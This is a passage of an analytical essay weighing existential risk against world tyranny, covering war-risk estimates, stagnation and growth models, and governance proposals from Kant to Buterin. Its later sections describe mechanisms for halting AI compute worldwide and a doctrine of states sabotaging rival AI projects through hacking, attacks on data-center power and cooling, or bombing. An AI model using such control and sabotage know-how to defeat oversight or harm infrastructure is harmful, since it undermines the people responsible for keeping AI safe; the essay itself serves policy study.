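This is the least reliable estimate in the series, because no war in the data killed even 1% of the number needed for extinction, and different curves fit the known wars about equally well. *Can a war cause human extinction?* tried 111 types of curve and found a typical yearly risk of about 1 in 15 trillion, while a power law gives about 1 in 8,000. In reply, Clare accepted that the earlier estimates were very likely too high, but thought that 1 in 15 trillion was far too low for a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads and improving biotechnology.

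Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours gives a 0.05% to 2% chance that war seriously damages the long-term future this century. The top of the range is forty times the bottom, so the estimate is of little help in comparing the risk of war with that of world government. A firmer point is that past wars are weak evidence about weapons that don't exist yet. If most of the danger comes from those weapons, the race to build them matters at least as much as the war itself.

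### What AI companies can show about states

Ord worried that competition between Microsoft and Google would push AI laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder to stop if their systems became too dangerous. The example of the AI company Anthropic shows how difficult it is for one competitor to slow down. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, as The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

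Competition left some room for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. A pause by one company does not stop its competitors, and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continued.

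Some problems caused by competition are easier to solve among companies than among states. A government can order every company in its territory to stop at once, and can punish any that cheats. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) adds that a dominant supplier of computing power could influence how much AI developers spend on safety. No authority can give such orders to the great powers. They also have more to fear from losing than companies do, because a defeated state may lose its independence, not just customers. A government may also refuse to restrain its own companies if it thinks a foreign rival will overtake them.

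States have some advantages, however, because only a few of them can compete at the frontier of an expensive technology and they don't need to show investors a profit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that must choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% chance of catastrophe. It examines when each would choose the pause out of self-interest, and suggests that a front-runner who feels sure of winning may be more tempted to race. Anthropic's delay showed that a pause by one competitor achieves little while the others continue, and this finding probably does apply to states.

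### Rivals as a check, and the danger of race talk

Rivals can also make one another safer. Clare pointed out that tense relations might speed up defensive technology, and that a divided world tries different policies, so countries are less likely to all make the same mistake. He left tension without war out of his model because he was so unsure whether it does more harm than good. A weaker state may also decide not to race at all. Emery-Xu and colleagues think Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, chose not to partly because they could see how far behind they were and how strongly other countries would react.

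Arms races do not always end in war. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Susan Sample, who found that most arms races are associated with a higher chance of conflict, but nuclear buildups are not. This may be because the threat of retaliation deters states from attacking. That threat does much less to prevent accidents, such as a pathogen leaking from a laboratory.

Another objection is that people can start a race by talking about one. The missile gap is the best example, since neither Khrushchev's boast nor the Air Force's estimate was true. In the models, a government cuts corners because of what it believes about its rival and about the value of a small lead. Either belief can be wrong, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous. Even an honest safety warning might have this effect. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate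 Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory whose report of a dangerous capability may also reveal something about its research progress to a competitor.

Governments should therefore demand good evidence before they announce that they are in a race. But avoiding talk of a race would not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons program, which grew in secret while the United States was destroying its own stockpiles. Checking what a rival is really doing would help in both cases. It would have shown the Americans that the Soviets had only four missiles, and it might have exposed the Soviet laboratories years before anyone defected.

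## Why some longtermists fear stagnation too

Some longtermists disagree that slower progress is the safest response to dangerous races. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the best known of them, argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a long halt in progress could be deadly because it might leave humanity able to destroy itself but not yet able to protect itself. His concern is survival, whereas Thiel fears stagnation mainly for its effect on politics.

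A Happier World, a video channel that summarized the book's chapter on stagnation, gives the example of a world stuck with 1920s technology, which would eventually have run out of fossil fuels and collapsed. Today's world has better sources of energy, but it also has nuclear weapons and the beginnings of the technology to engineer pandemics. If technology stopped advancing now, people would face those dangers year after year without the inventions that might end them.

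MacAskill did not expect a halt to last forever. Culture would keep changing, and eventually some society would start growing again. But this might take a long time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that stagnation lasts two centuries and a 10% chance that it lasts ten thousand years. The expected length is:

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

Stagnation ends if even one country restarts growth, so this part of the argument favors political fragmentation. MacAskill worried that under a world government, a single global culture might be especially hostile to science.

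### Why progress might slow down

One reason to expect a slowdown is that ideas are getting harder to find. In 1905 Albert Einstein transformed physics while working as a patent clerk. The Large Hadron Collider, which discovered the Higgs boson, took thousands of people and about $5 billion. MacAskill cited the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that a given amount of American research produces only about a fortieth as much progress as in the 1930s. He assumed that each doubling of technology takes four times as much research as the last, so if one doubling took 10 years and the number of researchers stayed the same, the next three would take 40, 160 and 640 years.

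So far the world has sustained technological progress by adding researchers, which will be hard to continue if the population shrinks. MacAskill relied on a University of Washington projection that world population will peak soon after 2050 and fall substantially by 2100. He compared the result to a world in which all new technology came from Switzerland, which is inventive but too small to drive much progress alone. He put the chance of stagnation this century at 35% and thought it the most likely path.

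In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2022) objected that MacAskill did not distinguish carefully enough between a model and a forecast. The Stanford economist Chad Jones, whose work on population MacAskill used, had written that his results "are not a forecast" and that AI might keep living standards rising even with fewer people. Schliesser also complained that MacAskill neglected institutions and education. If poorer countries educated their people as well as Switzerland does, the world would have many more researchers.

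If MacAskill's fourfold figure is right, more education would delay the slowdown but not prevent it. Quadrupling the world's researchers would keep only the next doubling on schedule, and the one after that would need four times as many again. But nobody knows whether the figure will hold for centuries, and Schliesser was right that small errors in a growth model become large over that long.

Progress in AI since 2022 is a stronger reason to doubt the forecast. In the book, MacAskill thought there was perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050, and he was far from sure it would arrive this century. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had "really changed" his view and took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. AI systems now do a growing share of research, and companies can run more copies of them even if the population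 falls. A slowdown caused by a shortage of researchers therefore looks much less likely than it did in 2022. Governments could still cause one deliberately by banning advanced AI worldwide, which would remove the most promising way around the shortage.

### How wealth might buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built an economic model of the danger MacAskill described. In its simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If *H* is the hazard added up over all future time, then:

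chance of surviving forever = exp(−*H*)

Humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if *H* is finite, which requires the hazard to fall toward zero fast enough. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays where it is, *H* grows without limit, and catastrophe is certain in the end. Going back to an earlier level of technology would not help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagined a shock that returned the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

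Faster progress cannot increase *H* in this version because, much as Tabarrok argued, it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology.

This does not explain why the hazard would ever fall. In the fuller model, technology makes the world both richer and more dangerous, and a planner decides how much wealth to give up for safety:

hazard = *k* × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ

*A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share *x* of that. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous methods of production. *k* is a constant, α measures how quickly technology adds danger, and β measures how much safety people get by consuming less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed that β is larger than α, and used α = 1 and β = 2 in a simulation. With those values, if technology doubles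 and people go on consuming the same amount, *x* halves and the hazard is multiplied by:

2 × (½)² = ½

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds little to their lives and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more and more on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner called this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

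The hazard falls fast enough only if extra consumption quickly becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, which the model measures with a parameter, γ. When γ is above 1, each further 1% of consumption is worth less than the last, and humanity can survive indefinitely. When γ is 1 or less, the hazard levels off or falls too slowly, and even the best policy cannot prevent an eventual catastrophe.

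The simulation sets γ at 1.5, in line with common estimates in macroeconomics. It starts in 1949 and puts today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks at just under 0.2% around 2049, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. If technology jumped ahead ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is an illustration, not a forecast.

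Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But health care mostly benefits the patient, whereas preventing a pandemic also protects countries that paid nothing toward it. Health spending is therefore weak evidence that governments will pay enough to protect the world.

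### When faster growth raises the risk

The planner in the model acts for everyone, as a well-run world government would. Suppose instead that ten equal states each choose their own level of safety and care only about their own citizens. Each would count only a tenth of the harm that its risks impose on the world. With the simulation's values, and once safety spending is high, the hazard would be roughly six times what the planner would choose:

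10⁰·⁸ ≈ 6.3

(The exponent is β/(β + γ − 1), or 2/2.5.) The hazard would still fall as the states got richer. An arms race could be worse, because richer rivals can also afford more weapons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) names lack of coordination as something that could stop the decline. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accepted that a severe and lasting policy failure could make faster growth more dangerous. A divided world may therefore be more able to restart growth but less able to use its wealth to reduce risk.

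Faster growth also has to speed up protective technology as well as dangerous technology. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival drops to zero. They thought supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development.

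Growth is harder to defend in Bostrom's urn model, where each ball is a new technology. The danger there comes from drawing a new ball, rather than from living with existing technologies as in the basic model. If each ball carries the same risk however fast people draw, speeding up only brings the disaster sooner, and the safest course is to stop drawing forever.

The world faces both kinds of danger, since nuclear weapons already exist and new inventions may be worse. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that if any risky technology already exists, the safest growth rate is typically above zero and could easily be high. Growing faster than that rate would still add risk.

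### Pauses, plateaus and permanent stagnation

A plateau can be safer than growth in any given year and still be more dangerous overall. Suppose one world stays at a risk of 0.1% a year for 1,000 years. Its chance of catastrophe is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Another world keeps advancing. It faces a risk of 0.3% a year for 100 years and is safe after that:

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If the first world starts growing again after its plateau, it still has to get through the dangerous century. MacAskill made this point in a note to *What We Owe the Future*, where he called the risk from stagnation "purely additive". The total chance of catastrophe is then:

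1 − 0.368 × 0.740 ≈ 73%

A short pause at low risk can instead reduce the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose people stop for 20 years at a risk of 0.01% a year, and use the time to develop safeguards that cut the risk in the dangerous century from 0.3% to 0.25% a year. The total chance of catastrophe falls from 26% to about 22%. Even if the risk during the pause were 0.1% a year, the total would be about 24%. But a pause that produced no better safeguards would only add risk.

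Supporters of a pause can appeal to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). A civilization that spread through space could support enormous numbers of happy people, so each year of delay loses a great many possible lives. But a catastrophe would lose far more, because it would lose all the years that follow. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of 1,000 years loses a millionth of it, while a one-percentage-point higher chance of survival adds an expected 10 million years. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

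Even if delay itself loses little of the future, it can still be dangerous. The thousand-year plateau uses up only a millionth of the future, but it also has a 63% chance of losing everything that would have followed. Both Bostrom's argument and MacAskill's therefore depend on whether a halt raises or lowers the chance of survival. The argument that delay itself matters little is also much weaker for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because none of them could wait 1,000 years for a cure.

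Permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, even if nobody dies. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that the loss would be nearly as great as from extinction. A world that achieves a ten-millionth of 1% of its potential is hardly better than one that achieves nothing, when compared with a world that achieves half. For a longtermist who accepts this, the most important question about a government that halts technological progress is whether anyone could ever restart it.

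### Whether the danger will ever pass

The calculation for the advancing world assumed that it becomes safe after 100 years. If the risk instead stayed at 0.3% a year, the chance of catastrophe over the full 1,000 years would be:

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The plateau, at 63%, would then be the better choice.

Philosophers call the belief that the danger is temporary the "time of perils" hypothesis. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, define it as the claim that extinction risk is much higher now than in the past, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then fall permanently to a very low level. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If that risk never fell, the chance over 1,000 years would be:

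1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that supporters of the hypothesis have barely explained why the risk would fall, beyond suggesting that people will become wiser. If the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long whatever people do now, so preventing a catastrophe this century would save far fewer future lives. That would weaken the longtermist case for making great sacrifices, or risking tyranny, to prevent such a catastrophe.

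According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on the subject, he considers the growth model the best argument for the hypothesis. But he objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. He was criticizing an earlier version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. In the 2024 version, the hazard rises directly with technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the objection.

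It does answer that objection, but the model still assumes that β is larger than α, which roughly means that protection can keep up with new dangers. Nobody has measured either number. If β were no larger than α, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall toward zero. Aschenbrenner acknowledged a similar limit in the original *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), where catastrophe becomes unavoidable if a larger economy adds too much danger and research yields too little.

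Jebari and Adler give a political reason to expect extinction risk to fall. They argue that several theories of international relations predict a world system of governance within a century or two, and that such a system would make great-power war and arms races less likely. They count anything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a centralized world state as such a system. They say these arrangements are quite similar as ways of reducing extinction risk, but they are very different for someone who also fears permanent tyranny.

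## Proposals for common rules without a world state

Anyone who fears both tyranny and extinction would prefer a voluntary union of states to a centralized world state, if the union worked. Several authors have therefore looked for common rules strong enough to stop a ruinous arms race but too weak to support a world tyranny. Anyone proposing such rules has to explain who would enforce them, what would happen if a state broke them, and whether people could later undo them.

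### Kant's league of free states

Kant, in *Perpetual Peace*, held that states with no common law are in a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because any of them might attack. He wanted a league that would end all wars, rather than a single war as a peace treaty does. Its members would protect one another's freedom without submitting to common laws or to anyone who could compel them. A powerful republic would form the core, and other states would gradually join. Kant expected republics to be peaceful because their citizens have to consent to a war and know that they will fight it and pay for it, whereas a monarch can start one without giving up any personal comforts.

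He also wanted states to abolish standing armies over time, because armies frighten neighbors into arming. He wanted them to stop using assassins and poisoners, since such methods spread and could lead to a war of extermination, with peace only in "the vast burial ground of the human race". He opposed any state interfering by force in another's government. He thought a badly governed country should serve as a warning to the rest, which is close to Caplan's point about the value of comparing different policies.

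A league of states would protect well against a permanent world tyranny because its members would keep their own governments and could leave if the league went wrong. Kant thought that despotism produces peace by weakening everyone, on the "graveyard of freedom", whereas a league would produce it through a balance among states and "their most vigorous competition".

Kant's league would do much less than a world state to stop an arms race, because nobody could enforce its rules. Kant called the league a "negative surrogate" for a world republic and warned that hostilities could break out again at any time. He also wrote that reason requires states to accept public laws, as individuals do, and to form a growing state that would eventually include every nation. He settled for a league because states did not want anything stronger. Pauline Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004)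 that he objected to forcing states into such a union, and saw the voluntary league as a step toward it. If so, Kant is a weaker authority against world government than Rawls supposed.

The record of later leagues is mixed. Established democracies have rarely, if ever, fought one another, which fits Kant's hopes for republics. But when the League of Nations condemned Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1933, Japan left the League and kept Manchuria.

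Other states survived that defection, but they might not survive one involving a more dangerous technology. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) thinks that if science continues under its present institutions, scientists will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", instructions that are cheap and simple to follow for the kind of attack in Bostrom's Type 1. Kant's rule against forcible interference would protect a government that failed to control the use of such a recipe.

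### Burnham's proposed compact on AI

A current proposal has much in common with Kant's league. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

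The announcement names no one who would enforce any of this. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the G20 cannot compel its members. In September, the United States said it would press them not to create new bodies to oversee AI. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarizes a Politico analysis, Britain will start by seeking consensus on technical standards and will have to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions.

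A voluntary compact could still be useful. Stan noted that governments cite the G20's agreed language when they regulate at home. If incident reports and independent checks worked, other states would also learn sooner that a country was taking dangerous risks, though they would have no agreed way to stop that country. The compact poses almost no risk of world tyranny, because governments could stop complying.

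### Deudney's mutual restraint

Daniel Deudney, whose warning about space settlement Crawford disputed, wants restraints that bind states more tightly than Kant's league would. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argued that people need protection both from attack by neighbors whom no authority restrains and from oppression by any authority set up to restrain them. He used the term "negarchy" for an arrangement in which armed groups bind one another so that none can attack or rule the rest.

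The number of people such an arrangement must include depends on the weapons of the time. When armies marched on foot, a small country could be reasonably safe alone. Industrial weapons enlarged the area within which groups could quickly destroy one another, and nuclear missiles extended it to the whole planet. Deudney concluded that the nuclear powers must restrain one another through deep arms control. Such arms control would also protect people from their own leaders, since a president who can launch missiles within minutes has more power over life and death than any king had.

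Deudney's main historical example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The states kept their own militias, while the federal government had divided powers and a small army. For more than seventy years, this arrangement mostly prevented both war among the states and a central despotism. It also protected slavery, so restraint among governments does not guarantee freedom for the people they govern. When eleven states seceded, the others defeated them in a war that killed more than 600,000 people and left the federal government much stronger. Deudney's system should prevent both war and this kind of centralization.

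Modern arms control has the opposite weakness, because states can leave it easily. A country can withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments imposed sanctions, but the sanctions did not make it disarm.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney applied the same reasoning to space. He wanted states to give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future and to use space mainly to protect the Earth. His proposal resembles the ban that Hanson fears, and a single expanding colony could defeat either. But independent states would maintain Deudney's limits by agreement and could change their minds.

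### A narrow authority for the biggest disputes

For dangers from rivalry between states, Bostrom's argument requires only a reliable way to settle the highest-stakes disputes. An authority that did this could leave most other matters to states, so people would keep much more of the exit option than under a world state that ran everything.

An authority with a narrow purpose would still need a lot of power. To stop the strongest state from building a forbidden weapon, it would have to be stronger than that state, at least in the relevant field. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic work everywhere and no great power could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected it. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council do have a veto, which prevents the Council from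 oppressing them but also from stopping them.

Someone would also have to decide which disputes counted as important enough. If the authority decided for itself, it could extend its power by calling more things a threat. A separate court could decide instead, but it would have no forces of its own to make the authority obey its rulings.

As a safeguard, the authority could expire every 25 years unless most states voted to renew it. But a few states could then prepare to build the forbidden weapon as soon as a vote failed.

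### MacAskill's long reflection

William MacAskill would put off humanity's most permanent decisions until people know more about what a good future would be. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's review of *What We Owe the Future*, quotes his ideal of a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and can debate what makes a good life. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before locking in values or spreading across the stars.

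Until then, he wants to keep as many options open as possible. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he favors free speech, political experiments and fairly free migration, so that people can leave bad societies for better ones. He also suggests trying out new institutions in charter cities, which have their own laws. The reviewer concludes that longtermism should appeal to people who want limited government and free markets.

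MacAskill argues that an entirely laissez-faire approach would not work. He expects that without limits on competition, the ideologies with the greatest military power would eventually suppress the rest. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his suggestion of international norms or laws to keep any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law keeps one company from dominating a market.

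MacAskill admits that this creates a "lock-in paradox", because people would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. National constitutions already do something similar when they make it very hard to abolish elections and free speech, which leaves voters better able to change everything else.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson argues that MacAskill has confused two ways values might stop changing. One power might take over the world and impose its values, or competition among many groups might gradually favor the same values everywhere. MacAskill's rules would address the second by limiting competition, but in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to limit competition, or to keep the world in a long reflection, might impose lasting values of its own. He expects values to converge "a lot faster" if people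 give central organizations that power, and complains that MacAskill never considers the danger.

The reply is convincing against a limit on population. A country would be unlikely to shrink or divide itself to comply with a treaty, so someone would have to control its births, migration or borders by force. Population is also a poor measure of power, since India has about four times as many people as the United States but a much weaker military.

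Hanson's argument is less convincing against MacAskill's other suggestions. A single country can protect free speech, admit migrants or allow a charter city without a global authority, and can reverse the policy later. Hanson also endorses more experiments with institutions and says more deliberation probably would not hurt.

Hanson also doubts that an AI would keep its values forever just because it was immortal, since nations and firms can last a very long time and still change theirs. This partly weakens his own reply, because a global regulator might change its values too, and so be less likely to lock anything in. It could still do great harm before it changed.

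The long reflection has a further difficulty, since someone would have to protect it for centuries. Suppose that the body doing so had a 0.1% chance each year of falling under the control of people who wanted to impose their own values. Over 500 years, the chance that this happened at least once would be:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The yearly risk would have to be ten times lower to bring the chance down to about 5%. A weaker guardian would be less dangerous but might not be able to stop a state from resuming an arms race or sending a ship to another star. MacAskill's description also assumes that people are already safe from calamity. The long reflection is therefore better seen as a goal for after the world has escaped both catastrophes than as a way to escape them.

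### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make attacks fail than give anyone the power to forbid them. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. His examples include cleaner indoor air and better vaccines to guard against pandemics, and more secure software to guard against hackers. He called the approach "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential.

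Nobody has to enforce Buterin's approach, because people have their own reasons to want protection. A state that refused to take part could not undermine it for everyone else, as it could by breaking an arms treaty. The approach also avoids creating an authority that later generations might be unable to remove. But inventors cannot take back a published technology if it turns out to help attackers.

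Like Tabarrok's argument about antidotes, the approach depends on defenses that work and arrive in time. Nielsen describes "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. If there were an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth, he thinks the only likely protection would be to suppress the research leading to it. He considers that example implausible and worries more about easy-to-make self-replicating machines.

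In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin supplemented his defensive approach. He described a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips and let its rival's keep running.

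If each body independently had a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands, the chance that all three did would be:

0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

The chance that at least one did, and could therefore stop the world's AI chips by refusing to sign, would be much higher:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

It would therefore be hard to favor one side with the brake but much easier to cause a halt. The brake would also fail against a state that made its own chips without the lock, so governments would still need a way to find and stop secret factories.

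### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival states police one another. It argues that any state that seems close to building a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, would threaten every other state. The state might lose control of the system, or keep control and use it to dominate the others. Either way, its rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

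Sabotage could begin with spying and then escalate. Hackers might secretly spoil an AI's training, as the Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iran's nuclear program. If that failed, a state might openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that burying a data center to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They think states are already exposed to such sabotage and need only recognize it.

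*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary pause because armed forces want the most dangerous capabilities and each side would suspect the other of cheating. It also rejects a national project to win the race, which could provoke attacks or end in an "unshakable totalitarian regime". It proposes instead that states deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This plan at least accounts for defection, since every strong rival is ready to punish it, but weaker states would have little say in which projects were too dangerous.

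*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage may become much harder. If AI projects got good enough at resisting hackers and spies, the scheme would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

A simple model shows why. Let *q* be the chance that a rival's project leads to disaster for a state if nobody interferes. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *w* the chance that sabotage starts a war. If the war would be as bad as the disaster, sabotage is worth the risk when:

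*s* × *q* > *w*

Suppose *q* is 20%. If hacking works half the time and carries a 5% risk of war, it reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, so the threat is believable. If only missiles would work, with a 90% chance of success and a 30% risk of war, they would reduce the chance of disaster by 18 points. That is too little to justify the risk of war, so the rival can carry on building. But if the state later raises its estimate of *q* to 40%, the reduction becomes 36 points and the state has a reason to strike.

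Misunderstandings would make this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build data centers far from cities and allow inspections. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site is breaking the rules, so no state would have to reveal secrets. Even so, states may not agree on when a project becomes dangerous, and if AI takes over AI research gradually, there may never be a clear moment to strike.

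Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that shared prosperity will ease tensions until the powers can develop a superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits. The supervisors would then need to agree on whose instructions it should follow, and sabotage might no longer work if one of them took control. The scheme could give states more time, but they would eventually face the problem of trusting a common authority.

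In the meantime, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues would require AI projects to remain easy to attack. They point to the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses, and recommend a similar understanding that states will not fortify their largest data centers. They also want governments to develop better cyberattacks against AI projects. Buterin, by contrast, wants secure software to be available to everyone, which would protect a rival's data center as well as a hospital.

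## Why the balance between attack and defense decides so much

Buterin's defensive technology and the sabotage proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues both depend on whether attack or defense is easier, and so does the larger choice between one government and many. A state that can defend itself easily can tolerate neighbors that are hostile, careless or badly governed. If attack is easier, any one of those neighbors might destroy it.

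The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has either to join a larger unit or to arm heavily and distrust everyone. But if defense had a large enough advantage and states were of similar size, conquest would be nearly impossible, and the lack of a common government would become "relatively unimportant". States would still have trouble with shared problems such as pollution.

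### Two ways to measure the balance

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3:1 in favor of defense.

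Other authors measure how likely an attack is to succeed. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) suggests, as one measure, the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. The resources must be comparable because a strong state will usually beat a weak one even when defense has the advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) warns that authors often confuse the offense-defense balance with the balance of power in this way.

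The two measures usually move together, but they can give very different impressions of the same situation. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, use a formula that connects them:

chance that the attacker wins = *ma* / (*ma* + *d*)

Here *a* and *d* are the sizes of the attacking and defending forces, and *m* measures the advantage of attack. If *m* is one third, an attacker needs three times the defender's forces for an even chance of winning. By the cost measure, defense has a comfortable 3:1 advantage. But an attacker with forces equal to the defender's would still win a quarter of the time:

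(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25%

The same attacker would need 27 times the defender's forces for a 90% chance of success, but about 3% of the defender's forces for a 1% chance. A ratio of attacking to defending forces therefore means little unless it is given with the chance of success. Few governments would start a border war with a 1% chance of winning. But if an attack could end civilization, a 1% chance would be alarming, especially if many people could try it.

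### The security dilemma

Jervis used the term "security dilemma" to describe how many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Before the First World War, however, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, and any navy strong enough to do that could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, the British saw it as preparation for an invasion.

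How severe the dilemma is depends on two questions. One is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose one state adds $100 million of forces and its rival can offset each dollar with 50 cents. The rival adds $50 million. If the first state sees this as a new threat and responds at the same rate, it adds $25 million, and so on. The total approaches a limit:

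100 + 50 + 25 + … = $200 million

If it takes $1.50 to offset each dollar, the responses are $150 million, then $225 million, and they keep growing until somebody runs out of money or attacks.

The other question is whether striking first gives an advantage. If it does, a government that wants peace may attack because it fears its rival is about to. Jervis compared this to a police officer in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. Glaser and Kaufmann preferred to treat the advantage of striking first as a separate concept, because it mostly affects what happens in a crisis, while the cost ratio mostly affects arms races.

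They also wanted to judge the balance as if both sides used their weapons as well as possible. Otherwise, one army's mistakes can look like a fact about technology. Tanks are often said to have favored attack in the 1930s, but Fearon pointed out that most experts thought defense had the advantage between NATO and the Warsaw Pact decades later, when both sides had thousands of tanks. Germany may simply have learned to use tanks before its enemies did. Fearon still thought that anyone predicting what governments will do should look at their actual plans, even if those plans are bad.

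### Jervis's four worlds

It also matters whether other states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. A fortress cannot march into a neighbor's territory, so building one shows fairly peaceful intentions. Buying long-range bombers does not. Jervis combined this with the offense-defense balance to describe four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
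| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | 1. Doubly dangerous. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | 2. There is a security dilemma, but states can often manage it. Example: most of history |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | 3. No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that the other can track | 4. Doubly stable. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that nobody can find |

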